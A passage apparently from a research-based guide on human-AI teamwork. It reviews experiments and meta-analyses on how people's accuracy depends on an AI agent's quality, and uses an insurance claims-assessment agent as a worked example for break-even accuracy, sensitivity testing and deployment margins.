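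The two kinds of team did about equally well when the rings were large (p = 0.44), but the all-human teams did better with medium rings (p = 0.027) and small ones (p = 0.049). The researchers conclude that the gap grew with difficulty, although the last two results are not strong evidence with so few teams.

Alice used the controls about as often as the human in the same role, but her teammates used theirs much more than people in all-human teams did. They also talked less. They may have been correcting for movements they didn't trust Alice to make, which would have made their own movements harder to predict. Practice didn't remove the difference, which was significant in the second and third sessions but not the first, even though participants came to think more highly of Alice.

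The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the AI label from the effect of Alice's behaviour. The researchers ran all the all-human teams first and the teams with Alice afterwards, rather than assigning people to the two groups at random. The experimenter who operated Alice had also trained to behave consistently and talked more than the rest of the team. But lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because the experimenter knew the task and the person in that role in the all-human teams was new to it.

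### A better player in a worse team

Dell'Acqua, Bruce Kogut and Patryk Perkowski tested a real AI player in a cooperative video game, an experiment Kogut described to Harvard Business Review in 2024. In Super Mario Party's "Dash and Dine", 110 two-person teams collected ingredients for recipes over 12 one-minute rounds. After the sixth round, the researchers replaced one member of some teams with the game's built-in AI. Playing alone, the AI had collected 7.5 ingredients per round, compared with 6.4 for people.

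In the first round after the change, teams with an AI collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both members. The gap was about half as large over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last. The initial drop was larger for weaker players, and teams with highly skilled players collected slightly more after the AI joined.

The disruption also spread to other teams. Each team shared the playing area with another and had to avoid colliding with it. All-human teams that played beside a team with an AI did worse in the first round after the change, and their losses made up half of the total loss in that round. If the insurance company measured only the assessors who worked directly with a new agent, it could miss a similar effect on their colleagues.

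Kogut attributes the decline to lower motivation, effort and trust. But the comparison teams kept their original members, so part of the drop might have come from getting a new partner, whether human or AI. The study would have needed teams that received a new human partner to separate the effect of the AI from that of the change. Either way, a company that judged a new agent by its first few days might mistake a temporary drop during adjustment for a lasting decline.

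### What Overcooked and Hanabi add

A game-playing agent trained by playing with copies of itself may learn to depend on habits that human partners don't share. Researchers have studied this problem in Overcooked, a video game in which players cook meals together, and in Hanabi, a card game. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) note in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* that an earlier team had success with people in Overcooked using a method called fictitious co-play. This method trains the agent with a varied set of partners, including less skilled ones.

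In Hanabi, players build stacks of cards in order. They see each other's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited number of hints, so they have to work out why a partner gave a particular hint. In a 2021 experiment at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 29 people played with two AI agents. One was a learned agent that had helped set a record for play between unfamiliar AI partners, and the other was a simpler agent that followed fixed rules. Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but all 29 people preferred the simpler one. Many found the learned agent's hints and moves hard to understand.

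Siu and colleagues later tested a wider range of Hanabi agents. They first had the agents play with copies of themselves and with other kinds of agent. The highest possible score is 25.

| Agent | Average score with a copy of itself | Average score with other agents |
|---|---|---|
| OBL4 | 24.2 | 13.5 |
| OP+Aux | 23.9 | 16.4 |
| SmartBot | 23.3 | 10.4 |
| AP+Aux | 23.1 | 16.1 |

These agents scored within about a point of each other when paired with their own copies, but up to six points apart with unfamiliar partners. The agent that scored best with its own copy came third with unfamiliar partners. If a developer replaced OP+Aux with OBL4 because OBL4 scored higher with a copy of itself, the new version might be worse with other partners.

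The researchers then had 241 people each play four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. The team's final score only weakly predicted which agent people preferred. An agent's ability to work with other AI agents and the variety of its actions were better predictors. People also seemed to dislike moves that looked irrational, such as throwing away a card the agent knew it could play. An update can therefore make people like an agent less without lowering the team's score, and they may stop using it if they have the choice.

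## Testing the team at several levels of agent quality

The insurance company can measure its team's sensitivity by having assessors work with better and worse versions of the agent. It should use old claims, so that a deliberately bad recommendation can't harm anyone, and it should have experts decide the right answers before the test. The procedure has seven steps.

1. The company chooses the outcome it wants to protect, such as the share of claims decided correctly or the number of serious injury claims wrongly refused. It does this before the test, so that it can't later pick whichever outcome looks best.
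2. Assessors judge some claims without the agent. The company divides the claims at random, so that these are about as hard as the rest.
3. Assessors work with at least three levels of agent quality. They all start with the current agent, which is right 90% of the time. One group then keeps it, a second group moves to a version that is right 85% of the time, and a third moves to one that is right 75% of the time. The group that keeps its agent shows how much performance changes through practice or tiredness alone.
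4. Every group gets enough claims on which the company knows the agent is wrong.
5. Assessors record one judgment before they see the advice and another afterwards.
6. The test continues long enough for assessors to adapt, and the company compares the first claims after the change with later ones.
7. The company reports the loss in points of accuracy, in errors, and as a share of the benefit. If joint accuracy falls from 90% to 87.5% and assessors reach 80% alone, the team loses 2.5 points, makes 25% more errors and loses 25% of its benefit.

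Asking assessors for a judgment before they see the advice can change the result. In ChatBench, the gap between users of the strong and weak models was smaller when people tried the question before using the model. If assessors normally see the advice as soon as they open a claim, some should see it immediately in the test too. Researchers have studied this situation less. Only four of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed showed people the advice from the start.

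### Why one level of quality is not enough

If the company tested only its current agent, it might learn that the team gets 90% of claims right. If it also recorded r₊ and r₋, it could calculate the slope for assessors who keep using the agent in the same way. But it wouldn't learn whether assessors with a worse agent would do that or stop consulting it.

If the company tests only two levels, it can calculate only the average sensitivity between them. Suppose joint accuracy is 90% with a 90% agent, 87.5% with an 85% agent, and 80% with an 80% agent, because the assessors have stopped relying on it. The sensitivity is 0.5 for the first five-point decline and 1.5 for the second. A company that tested only the best and worst versions would calculate a sensitivity of 1, which is too high for the first decline and too low for the second. Joint accuracy may even rise when the agent's falls, since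 a more capable AI can make the team less accurate in the model by Kong and colleagues.

The diagram experiment in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* used three levels of quality. The average bid for the tool fell by a similar amount at each step, with no sign of a threshold at which people suddenly gave up on it. But bids don't measure how well people perform with a tool, so the company would need to measure both use and performance.

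A test needs many decisions to detect a small decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in joint accuracy from 90% to 85%, the company would need about 680 decisions at each level of agent quality, and about 2,500 for a fall from 90% to 87.5%. Both figures assume independent decisions, and the company would usually need more because one assessor's decisions tend to resemble each other. A larger decline takes fewer decisions to detect, but people may respond to it differently than to a small one. The company can at least check whether assessors reject more correct advice after a small decline, which would be an early sign of abandonment.

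### Three ways to make a worse agent

The simplest way to vary the agent's quality is to change a random sample of the current agent's right answers to wrong ones, which gives the company exact control over its accuracy. If the company sampled from all the answers instead, some changes would correct mistakes. With two possible answers per claim, changing 10% of all answers would lower the agent's accuracy from 90% to 82%, not 80%.

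Random mistakes may be easier to catch than a real agent's. They fall on easy and hard claims alike, while a real agent may fail mostly on claims that assessors also find hard. An explanation that no longer matches the changed answer would also reveal the mistake. Both problems would make the team look less sensitive to the agent's quality than it is. But if a changed answer keeps the original's high confidence rating, the team may look too sensitive, because a real agent might have given a lower rating that warned assessors.

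Realistic AI mistakes are hard to invent by hand. Researchers often use a "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person secretly plays the part of the machine, but *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, notes that realistic simulations are difficult to design. In *Wizard of Errors*, Jansen and Colombo (2022) asked ten design students to imitate an image-recognition system that identified cooking ingredients. The students mostly chose mistakes that made sense to a person, such as confusing two similar ingredients, and hardly any that looked absurd. They also gave their right answers higher confidence ratings than their wrong ones, which real systems don't reliably do. Their simulated system was wrong about coconut oil 85% of the time, against an average of 32% for the other ingredients, partly because some students didn't know what coconut oil looked like.

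A real but weaker model avoids these problems because its mistakes come with its own explanations and confidence ratings. However, it may also be slower, write less clearly, or get some claims right that the stronger model gets wrong. The company then can't tell how much of the decline in the team's performance came from lower accuracy. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 15 used a real AI system and seven used a simulated one.

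The company can also replay mistakes its agent has made. These are realistic, but the company's records leave out the mistakes nobody noticed, so assessors may again do better in the test than at work. The records also lack any new kinds of mistakes that an update introduces. If the agent and a person act together in a shared task, a recording of the agent can't respond when the person acts differently from the person in the original case.

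To judge a particular update, the company should test the actual new version. For quality levels that no available version has, the company can use altered answers.

### Scoring the loss and recovery

Liu proposed the Resilience Stress Test, a standard way to score how well people perform when AI advice gets worse. It starts by dividing performance after the change, q, by performance before it, q₀:

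p = q / q₀

A p of 0.9 means that people still perform at 90% of their earlier level. Two measures summarise what happens over the rest of the test:

- the deepest loss, D, is 1 minus the lowest value of p
- the retained function, FR, is 1 minus the average shortfall, where the shortfall in each period is 1 − p, or zero if performance is above its earlier level

Suppose two assessors are each right on 90% of claims with the original agent. The agent then gets worse, and each assessor judges four more blocks of 100 claims.

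| Assessor | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | D | FR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 78% | 81% | 81% | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| B | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% | 0.13 | 0.87 |

For assessor A, the values of p are 0.80, 0.87, 0.90 and 0.90. Her deepest loss is 0.20, and her average shortfall is 0.13, which gives an FR of 0.87. Assessor B has the same FR but a smaller deepest loss. Neither measure shows that A partly recovered and B did not, so Liu also suggests reporting when performance returns to a chosen share of its earlier level and stays there. With a threshold of 90%, A recovers in the third block and B never recovers.

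Both assessors averaged 78%, so if they would have been right on 80% of claims alone, the worse agent harmed them despite an FR of 0.87. FR can't show this here because q₀ is their performance with the good agent. Liu allows either unaided performance or stable performance before the change as the baseline, so the company should state which it used and report the benefit as well. FR also depends on the length of the baseline period. In the chess data, Liu's FR was 0.39 when the baseline covered ten decisions and 0.44 when it covered twenty.

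Liu uses different measures when an otherwise useful agent gives wrong advice on a few cases. B⁻ is the share of those cases people get right before the advice, CP⁻ is the share they get right after it, and Δ⁻ = CP⁻ − B⁻ is the change. An assessor who is right on 80% of such claims before the advice and 45% after it has a Δ⁻ of −0.35. CP⁻ is the same as r₋, and Δ⁻ equals −L, where L is the loss from wrong advice.

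Someone who ignored all advice would have a Δ⁻ of zero and appear perfectly resilient. Liu therefore recommends also reporting how well people perform when the advice is right, so that a company doesn't reward a screen design that merely discourages people from using the agent.

### Better self-assessment without better performance

Liu applied these measures to an earlier experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which 249 people solved two batches of logical reasoning problems with AI advice. Some received a tutorial meant to help them judge their own performance. Among those who misjudged it at first, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14. But the tutorial did not noticeably improve people's answers when the advice was wrong. The estimated effect was a loss of 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.9 to +6.0).

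The company therefore can't assume that training which improves self-assessment will also help assessors catch the agent's mistakes. The interval is still consistent with a modest gain, and training assessors on the agent's typical mistakes might work better than training them on their own. The improvement in self-assessment may also be smaller than it looks, because people selected for a poor first score tend to do better the second time even without training.

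The evidence for the Resilience Stress Test is still limited. Liu, its only author, tested it on public data from five earlier experiments with a total of 1,074 participants, and had already inspected those data while developing the method. Only the chess experiment changed the agent's quality partway through. The results show that the measures are practical to calculate, but researchers still need to test them in an experiment designed for the purpose.

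### Joint Activity Testing and the nurse study

A second method focuses more on the difficulty of individual cases. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo describe how their laboratory at Ohio State University tests people and machines together as the challenge increases. They plot joint performance against the level of challenge and use the curve to predict performance in situations they didn't test. They look especially for brittleness, a point at which performance collapses. Ohio State's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* promotes the method for commercial use, so the university has an interest in its success. An outside review, *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), calls the work promising but "not yet definitive".

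The researchers who developed the method used it in a study of nurses, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 and summarised in their AI Frontiers article *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. They worked with no AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both the prediction and the notes.

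Participants' ratings separated emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than without AI when the AI's predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. For example, if participants without AI rated emergencies three points higher than other patients on average, the most correct predictions would widen that gap to between 4.6 and 5 points. A 100% loss would eliminate the gap, and a 120% loss would mean that participants were more worried about the patients who were not emergencies.

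Nurses easily handled some cases that the algorithm did badly on, but they consistently misjudged those cases when they saw its misleading predictions. The notes alone had a similar but smaller effect, and adding them to the predictions made no significant difference. The study's follow-up analysis suggests that participants didn't reliably recognise which predictions were wrong.

The harm from the worst predictions was larger than the gain from the best ones. If every case had either the best or the worst predictions, between 59% and 69% of cases would need the best ones for the gains to offset the harm. Some real cases fall between these extremes, so this range is only a rough guide. The study had ten cases, so the extreme results may depend on very few patients.

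The study also doesn't measure the effect of a small decline in the AI's overall accuracy. It compares the cases on which an algorithm did best with those on which it did worst, so it shows how people respond to good and bad advice, but not whether they would become warier if bad advice became more common. To find that out, the company needs groups whose agent gets worse, as in the third step of the procedure.

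### The amplification multiplier

Other researchers compare how much the team gains from an assistant with how much better the assistant is than the person. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt-collection cases in Los Angeles. In a default judgment, a court rules for the plaintiff because the defendant hasn't responded. Court staff must still check that the claim meets the legal requirements, and they have about four minutes per case.

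The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without an assistant based on the language model GPT-4.1. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes for each. The assistant advised whether the case met each of seven requirements and cited the relevant passages. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster than those without it.

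For each requirement, Worledge and colleagues calculated an amplification multiplier, which is the team's benefit divided by the difference between the assistant's accuracy and the unaided person's:

amplification = (T − h) / |a − h|

The table gives four of the seven results. The researchers calculated the multipliers before rounding the accuracies.

| Requirement | Unaided students | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Amplification |
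|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 1.17 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 1.88 |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 3.00 |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 0.17 |

The multiplier of 3.00 depends on a very small difference. The assistant was about one percentage point more accurate than unaided students on that requirement, or roughly two of the 204 reviews in each group. If the assistant had got one more review right, the multiplier would have fallen to 2. The teams' overall advantage over the assistant working alone was also not statistically significant.

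Amplification also doesn't measure sensitivity. The assessor from the earlier calculations is right 80% of the time alone and 90% of the time with an agent that is also right 90% of the time, so her amplification is 1. But she would still be right 85% of the time with an agent that is right only 80% of the time, so her sensitivity is 0.5. The two figures would match only if the benefit shrank steadily to zero as the agent's accuracy fell to hers. Worledge and colleagues tested only one version of their assistant, so we can't tell from their results how much a worse one would reduce the team's performance.

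In their study, three trained research assistants independently reviewed each of 188 past cases, and the researchers treated the majority view as the right answer. By that standard, at least 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented a default judgment, but the court had granted one in every case. The insurance company should be just as careful about treating its own past decisions as correct.

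### Common faults in these tests

Many tests include too few failures to show how people handle them. In the default-judgment study, two of the seven requirements, including the one with a multiplier of 3.00, had no defective cases, so the study could show whether students accepted valid cases but not whether they would notice a defect. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), a simulated AI made eight suggestions in each condition, of which five were the best choice, two were mediocre and one was the worst. With only one bad suggestion per condition, the test could show little about how an individual handles bad advice.

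Adding many more failures would also show assessors an agent much less accurate than the one they will use. The company can avoid this by giving different assessors wrong advice on different claims. If 20 assessors each judge 50 claims with an agent that is 90% accurate, they make 100 decisions after wrong advice, though each sees only five mistakes. That would be enough to estimate r₋ to within about ten percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if each assessor's decisions resemble one another. The failures would also cover many more cases than the five images in the dermatology study.

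Averages can hide rare but severe losses. Suppose an agent helps assessors get 38 more of 950 routine claims right but leads them to get 15 more of 50 serious injury claims wrong. Overall accuracy rises by 2.3 percentage points. If a mistake on a serious injury claim costs ten times as much as one on a routine claim, the added mistakes cost about four times as much as the agent saves. In AI Frontiers, the researchers behind the nurse study recommend separately examining the cases where the AI does well, struggles and fails. The company should also separate mistakes by cost.

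Participants may also be unusually alert because they know that the agent will fail. People in the spatial study were told that the AI's suggestions could be wrong, so that they wouldn't assume it was perfect. In the diagram experiment, participants earned ten cents each time they correctly predicted whether the tool would succeed, which gave them a reason to look for failures. Neither study tested how much these features changed people's behaviour. The company could test the effect of a warning by telling only some of its assessors that the agent might get worse. The others should receive only the information staff would normally get, with a full explanation afterwards.

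## Deciding whether to deploy an imperfect agent

The insurance company could not safely deploy an agent just because its accuracy exceeds 65% or 70%. Researchers who study alarms and other automated aids have estimated that these aids help people above a threshold in that range and harm them below it. But the evidence for both figures is weak, and some mistakes do more harm than others.

### The search for a minimum accuracy

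*The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) pooled 35 comparisons of how people performed with and without an imperfect aid. The benefit of an aid rose roughly linearly with its reliability, the share of cases it got right. People were estimated to perform better with an aid than without one only if its reliability was above 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.77). Reliability affected performance more when people had a high workload.

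Wickens and Dixon scored most comparisons as 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether people did significantly better with the aid, about the same, or significantly worse. These scores are crude because a small effect can be significant in a large study, while a large effect may not be significant in a small one. In their meta-analysis for the FAA, *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) used effect sizes instead. They estimated a crossover of 0.65 from 34 comparisons in 12 studies, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72.

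The two estimates support each other less than they seem to, because nine of the 12 studies were also in the earlier analysis. People did worse with an aid in only two of the 12 studies, and one research group ran both, using similar flight tasks. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossover.

Aids of similar reliability had opposite effects on different tasks. In one laboratory experiment, people searching for targets on a screen did far better with an aid that was right 67% of the time. In another, people operating a simulated drone did worse with an aid that was right 64% of the time.

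Most participants were not experts, so they may have had more to gain from an aid than air traffic controllers would. Rein and colleagues suggest that even an aid that is right 80% or 90% of the time could harm experienced controllers. The break-even formula shows how this could happen. Suppose an expert is right in 92% of cases when working alone, 96% after right advice and 72% after wrong advice. She gains four points from right advice and loses 20 from wrong advice, so her break-even accuracy is 83%.

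### How the aviation verdict depended on the count

Rein and colleagues wanted a standard for the Conflict Probe, a tool that warns controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft may come too close. Engineers had tested it on recorded traffic from control centres in Washington and Chicago, shifting the aircraft's timing to create enough conflicts. They defined a conflict as two aircraft less than five nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet vertically.

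The Washington test also included every pair of aircraft that came within 25 miles and 4,000 feet of each other. Giving no warning about a pair that stayed safely apart counted as a right answer. With these correct non-alerts included, the best versions of the tool were right in 95% to 97% of cases across the two centres, well above the 65% crossover. Without them, the same versions were right in only 19% to 33% of cases, well below the crossover.

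Neither count is satisfactory. A controller may learn something when the tool stays silent about two aircraft that are fairly close, but not when they are 24 miles apart. Rein and colleagues concluded that they needed controllers' advice on which pairs of aircraft to count before they could judge the tool.

The insurance company would face the same problem with an agent that flags fraud. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and the agent flags 15 of them along with 35 honest claims. The agent is right on 96% of all claims, but an agent that never flagged anything would be right on 98%. If the company leaves out the honest claims that the first agent didn't flag, that agent is right on only 27% of the rest.

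Comparing the assessor's mistakes with and without the agent avoids much of this problem. If the company adds 1,000 easy claims that she gets right either way, the agent's accuracy may rise, but the number of mistakes it prevents stays the same.

The FAA later tested the tool with eight controllers, who each worked through 12 simulated sessions (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016, *Evaluations of Conflict Probe Alert Reliability Requirements*). Technical problems made the tool less reliable than intended in many sessions, but controllers still performed better when it appeared on their main radar display, the only place they used it. A study of eight people isn't conclusive, but the result is another reason not to reject a tool on its accuracy alone.

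### How workload changes the result

A busy assessor has less time to check advice. In Schuler's experiments (*Navigating Imperfect Automation*, 2024), people looked for threats in images while doing a tracking task that required constant small corrections. They accepted lower accuracy on the images to give more attention to the tracking.

High workload can make the team more sensitive to changes in the agent's accuracy without changing the break-even accuracy. The assessor from the earlier calculations is right on 80% of claims alone, 95% after right advice and 45% after wrong advice. Suppose that during a busy month her accuracy falls to 74% alone and 25% after wrong advice, but stays at 95% after right advice. Her break-even accuracy remains 0.70, but her slope rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

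| Agent accuracy | Benefit in a normal month | Benefit in a busy month |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 points | 14 points |
| 80% | 5 points | 7 points |
| 60% | −5 points | −7 points |

When a worker is busy, she needs a good agent more, and a bad one does her more harm. A company that tests the agent only in quiet conditions will underestimate both.

The kind of mistake also matters when people have other work to do. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a steering task while watching for nearby aircraft with the help of an alert. The alert was right in 75% of cases in both experiments. In one, it made as many false alarms as misses, and in the other, four false alarms for every miss.

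The pilots responded more slowly to the alert that gave more false alarms, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better with it. They may have felt safer ignoring the traffic display while that alert was silent, because it missed fewer conflicts. The two alerts were equally accurate, so a minimum accuracy requirement would not have distinguished them. However, the comparison is between separate experiments and might not hold for an alert with many more false alarms.

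### How far above break-even the agent should be

Suppose the company measures its assessors under realistic conditions and finds a break-even accuracy of 70% and a slope of 0.5. It then tests an agent on 200 past claims, and the agent gets 156 right, or 78%. The agent is eight percentage points above break-even, so the expected benefit is half of that, or four points.

With only 200 claims, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's accuracy runs from about 72% to 84%, so the benefit could be from about one to seven points. If the agent's accuracy really is 78% but later falls to 72%, the benefit drops from four points to one, a loss of three-quarters.

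The company can allow for both risks before it deploys the agent. Let m be the measurement error, here about six points, and d the decline the company expects while the agent is in use. If the true accuracy is m points below the measured one and then falls by d points, the agent still helps only if:

measured accuracy − m − d > break-even accuracy

Rearranging this gives a rule for the margin:

measured accuracy − break-even accuracy > m + d

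The agent's margin is eight points. If the company expects a six-point decline, it needs a margin of 12 points to cover both the decline and the measurement error, so this agent fails. Testing 2,000 claims instead of 200 would reduce the measurement error to just under two points, and an agent that again scored 78% would narrowly pass. If the company expected a decline of eight points or more, the agent would fail no matter how many claims were tested. The company could estimate the likely decline from how much accuracy varied between the supplier's earlier versions, or between older and newer claims.

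Break-even accuracy is also an estimate. If it is uncertain by five points and the two errors are independent, the combined error is about 7.6 points (the square root of 5.7² + 5²). That leaves almost no room for a decline. Testing the agent on more claims wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about how assessors respond to wrong advice, so the company would also need data on more of the assessors' decisions.

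The gain from using the agent must also cover its costs. If the licence and the assessors' extra time are worth one point of the team's accuracy, the agent must be two points more accurate than it would otherwise need to be, because each point of its accuracy adds only half a point to the team's.

This rule is deliberately cautious because it assumes an unlucky test followed by the full expected decline. A company that can withdraw the agent quickly may reasonably accept a smaller margin, while one about to dismiss half its assessors should probably want a larger one.

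### When some mistakes cost more than others

A mistake on an injury claim may do far more harm than a small overpayment. Suppose each mistake caused by wrong advice costs k times as much as each mistake prevented by right advice. If G is the gain in accuracy from right advice and L is the loss from wrong advice, the break-even accuracy becomes:

a* = kL / (G + kL)

For the assessor, G is 0.15 and L is 0.35. The 78% agent's right advice prevents 117 mistakes per 1,000 claims, and its wrong advice causes 77. The last column shows the net benefit, measured in prevented mistakes.

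| Cost of a caused mistake, relative to a prevented one | Break-even accuracy | Net benefit per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 70% | 40 |
| Twice as high | 82% | −37 |
| Five times as high | 92% | −268 |

The agent stops being worthwhile once the average mistake it causes does about one and a half times as much harm as the average mistake it prevents, even though the team still makes fewer mistakes overall. High stakes alone don't raise the break-even accuracy, because if all mistakes become ten times as harmful, the harm the agent prevents and the harm it causes both increase tenfold.

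*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) reports a similar shift in simulations. In one, a program assigned 12 simulated workers to tasks over 400 rounds, based on its estimates of which work each preferred. Workers without an assignment found a suitable task themselves, so the program could easily make things worse. The researchers varied how often the estimates were right and how many rounds of a worker's time a wrong assignment wasted, from one to several.

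As the penalty for wrong assignments increased, the break-even accuracy rose from 0.655 to 0.720, 0.737, 0.760 and finally 0.779. By the formula, the harm from acting on a wrong belief was 1.9 times the benefit from acting on a right one at the lowest penalty, and 3.5 times at the highest.

These teams were simulated, so there was no person who could check more carefully as mistakes became more expensive. The simulation supports the idea that the threshold depends on cost, but its figures don't apply to insurance assessors.

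Beaumaster and Schrater also found that an inaccurate program could be useful if it rarely made the costly kind of mistake. They trained several programs that were right about the workers only 42% to 53% of the time, far below every threshold above. In 33 of 35 combinations of program and cost, using the program was still better than leaving the workers alone. In the two programs the researchers examined closely, fewer than 0.4% of the errors sent a worker to the wrong type of task. The insurance company should therefore measure how often its agent makes expensive mistakes as well as how often it is wrong.

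### When the agent would do better alone

An agent above its break-even accuracy improves on the assessor's own decisions, but the pair may still do worse than the agent by itself. The pair does better than the agent only if the assessor corrects more of its mistakes than she introduces by rejecting its right advice:

(1 − a)·r₋ > a·(1 − r₊)

Solving for a gives an upper limit of r₋ / (r₋ + 1 − r₊), which is 0.45/0.50 = 0.90 for this assessor. She does best by deciding alone when the agent's accuracy is below 70%, by using its advice when it is between 70% and 90%, and by leaving the decision to the agent when it is above 90%. Kong and colleagues' model has three similar regions.

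The upper limit can fall as the agent improves. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analysed seven clinical case studies and described a "dominance trap", in which people correct fewer of the AI's mistakes when it is much more accurate than they are. If the assessor's accuracy after wrong advice fell from 45% to 20%, the upper limit would fall from 90% to 80%.

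The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that many human-AI teams do worse than the AI would alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g; 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. But working with the AI improved people's own performance more when the AI was the stronger of the two, so these results don't mean that a company should choose a weaker agent.

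One study in the meta-analysis shows the contrast clearly. The researchers used the same screen design and an AI with the same accuracy for two different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A rule requiring 75% accuracy would have rejected both AIs, although people gained 14 points from one and nine from the other. But on the hotel reviews, the AI alone would have done better than people working with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

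Generative AI has not removed this gap. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits, so the first figure may be too high. The second is based on only 171 of the 1,955 effects, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the AI agents' errors may remain.

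Making a model more accurate won't necessarily increase the gain from combining it with a person. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) shows mathematically that this gain depends on how the person's and the model's errors overlap, as well as on how accurate they are. On a range of real-world forecasting tests, current models' errors didn't have the pattern needed for a gain. Instructing the models to make different mistakes from people had little effect.

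These averages mainly describe teams in which a person makes the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis. A company that gets poor results from this arrangement can still try others.

### Comparing the options

The 78% agent may be much better on some claims than on others. Suppose it got 128 of the 150 routine claims right (85%) but only 28 of the 50 injury claims (56%). Suppose also that it was highly confident on 120 of the 200 claims and got 108 of those right (90%). The table shows joint accuracy under six arrangements, before and after the agent's accuracy falls by six percentage points on all claims equally. The figures are for an assessor who, working alone, gets 80% of each kind of claim right and who responds to advice as before.

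| Arrangement | Accuracy with the 78% agent | Accuracy after the decline | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the agent | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0 |
| Show advice on every claim | 84.0% | 81.0% | 0.50 |
| Show advice on routine claims only | 85.8% | 83.5% | 0.38 |
| Show advice only when the agent is confident | 86.0% | 84.2% | 0.30 |
| Agent decides routine claims, assessor decides the rest | 84.0% | 79.5% | 0.75 |
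| Agent decides every claim | 78.0% | 72.0% | 1 |

Showing the agent's advice on every claim is the right choice when the agent is well above break-even on each important kind of claim. This agent is below break-even on injury claims, where its advice lowers the assessor's accuracy by seven points.

Limiting the agent to routine claims avoids that loss and also provides enough margin. The agent's accuracy on these claims is 15 points above break-even, more than the 12 points needed to cover measurement error and the expected decline. But if the company chose these claims because the agent happened to do well on them, the measured accuracy is probably too high. The company should test the agent on new routine claims before relying on the result.

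Showing advice only when the agent is confident works best in this example, but it requires confidence ratings that separate right answers from wrong ones. Assessors might also become less careful if they know they will see only confident advice. If their accuracy after wrong advice fell from 45% to 25%, joint accuracy would fall from 86.0% to 84.8%.

The Conflict Probe shows a red alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close, and a yellow alert when it predicts only that the safety margins around their expected positions will overlap. Controllers in the FAA's simulation found a large number of yellow alerts distracting, and Willems and colleagues suggest showing mainly red ones. However, the researchers didn't test a display with only red alerts, and controllers still wanted some information about near-conflicts.

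Telling people how confident the agent is, while still giving them all its advice, may help less. In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a "maybe" level to their alert. But the effect may depend on how informative the confidence ratings are, since people in *Beyond Accuracy* gained much more from informative ones.

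Asking assessors for their own judgment first is worth trying when the agent's mistakes are hard to notice and a second look is practical. It isn't in the table because its effect depends on how it changes people's responses to advice. In ChatBench, the gap between users of the strong and weak models was smaller when people answered first. A smaller gap protects the team if the agent gets worse, but people may also gain less when the agent gets better. The company would at least get a record of what assessors can do alone.

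Withholding the agent is right when its advice does more harm than good, or when its benefit doesn't cover its cost. The company can also give the agent to only some assessors. The dermatologists probably needed a more accurate agent than the art novices did, so the people with the most expertise may need the most accurate agent.

Dividing the claims between the agent and the assessor is no more accurate here than showing advice on every claim, and it is more sensitive to a decline in the agent's quality. However, it saves the assessor from reading three-quarters of the claims. There is little direct evidence on such arrangements. The 2024 meta-analysis included only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant.

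In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways, and the researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for their number. Xu and colleagues obtained only a small gain by assigning questions according to confidence, which is also a reason for caution.

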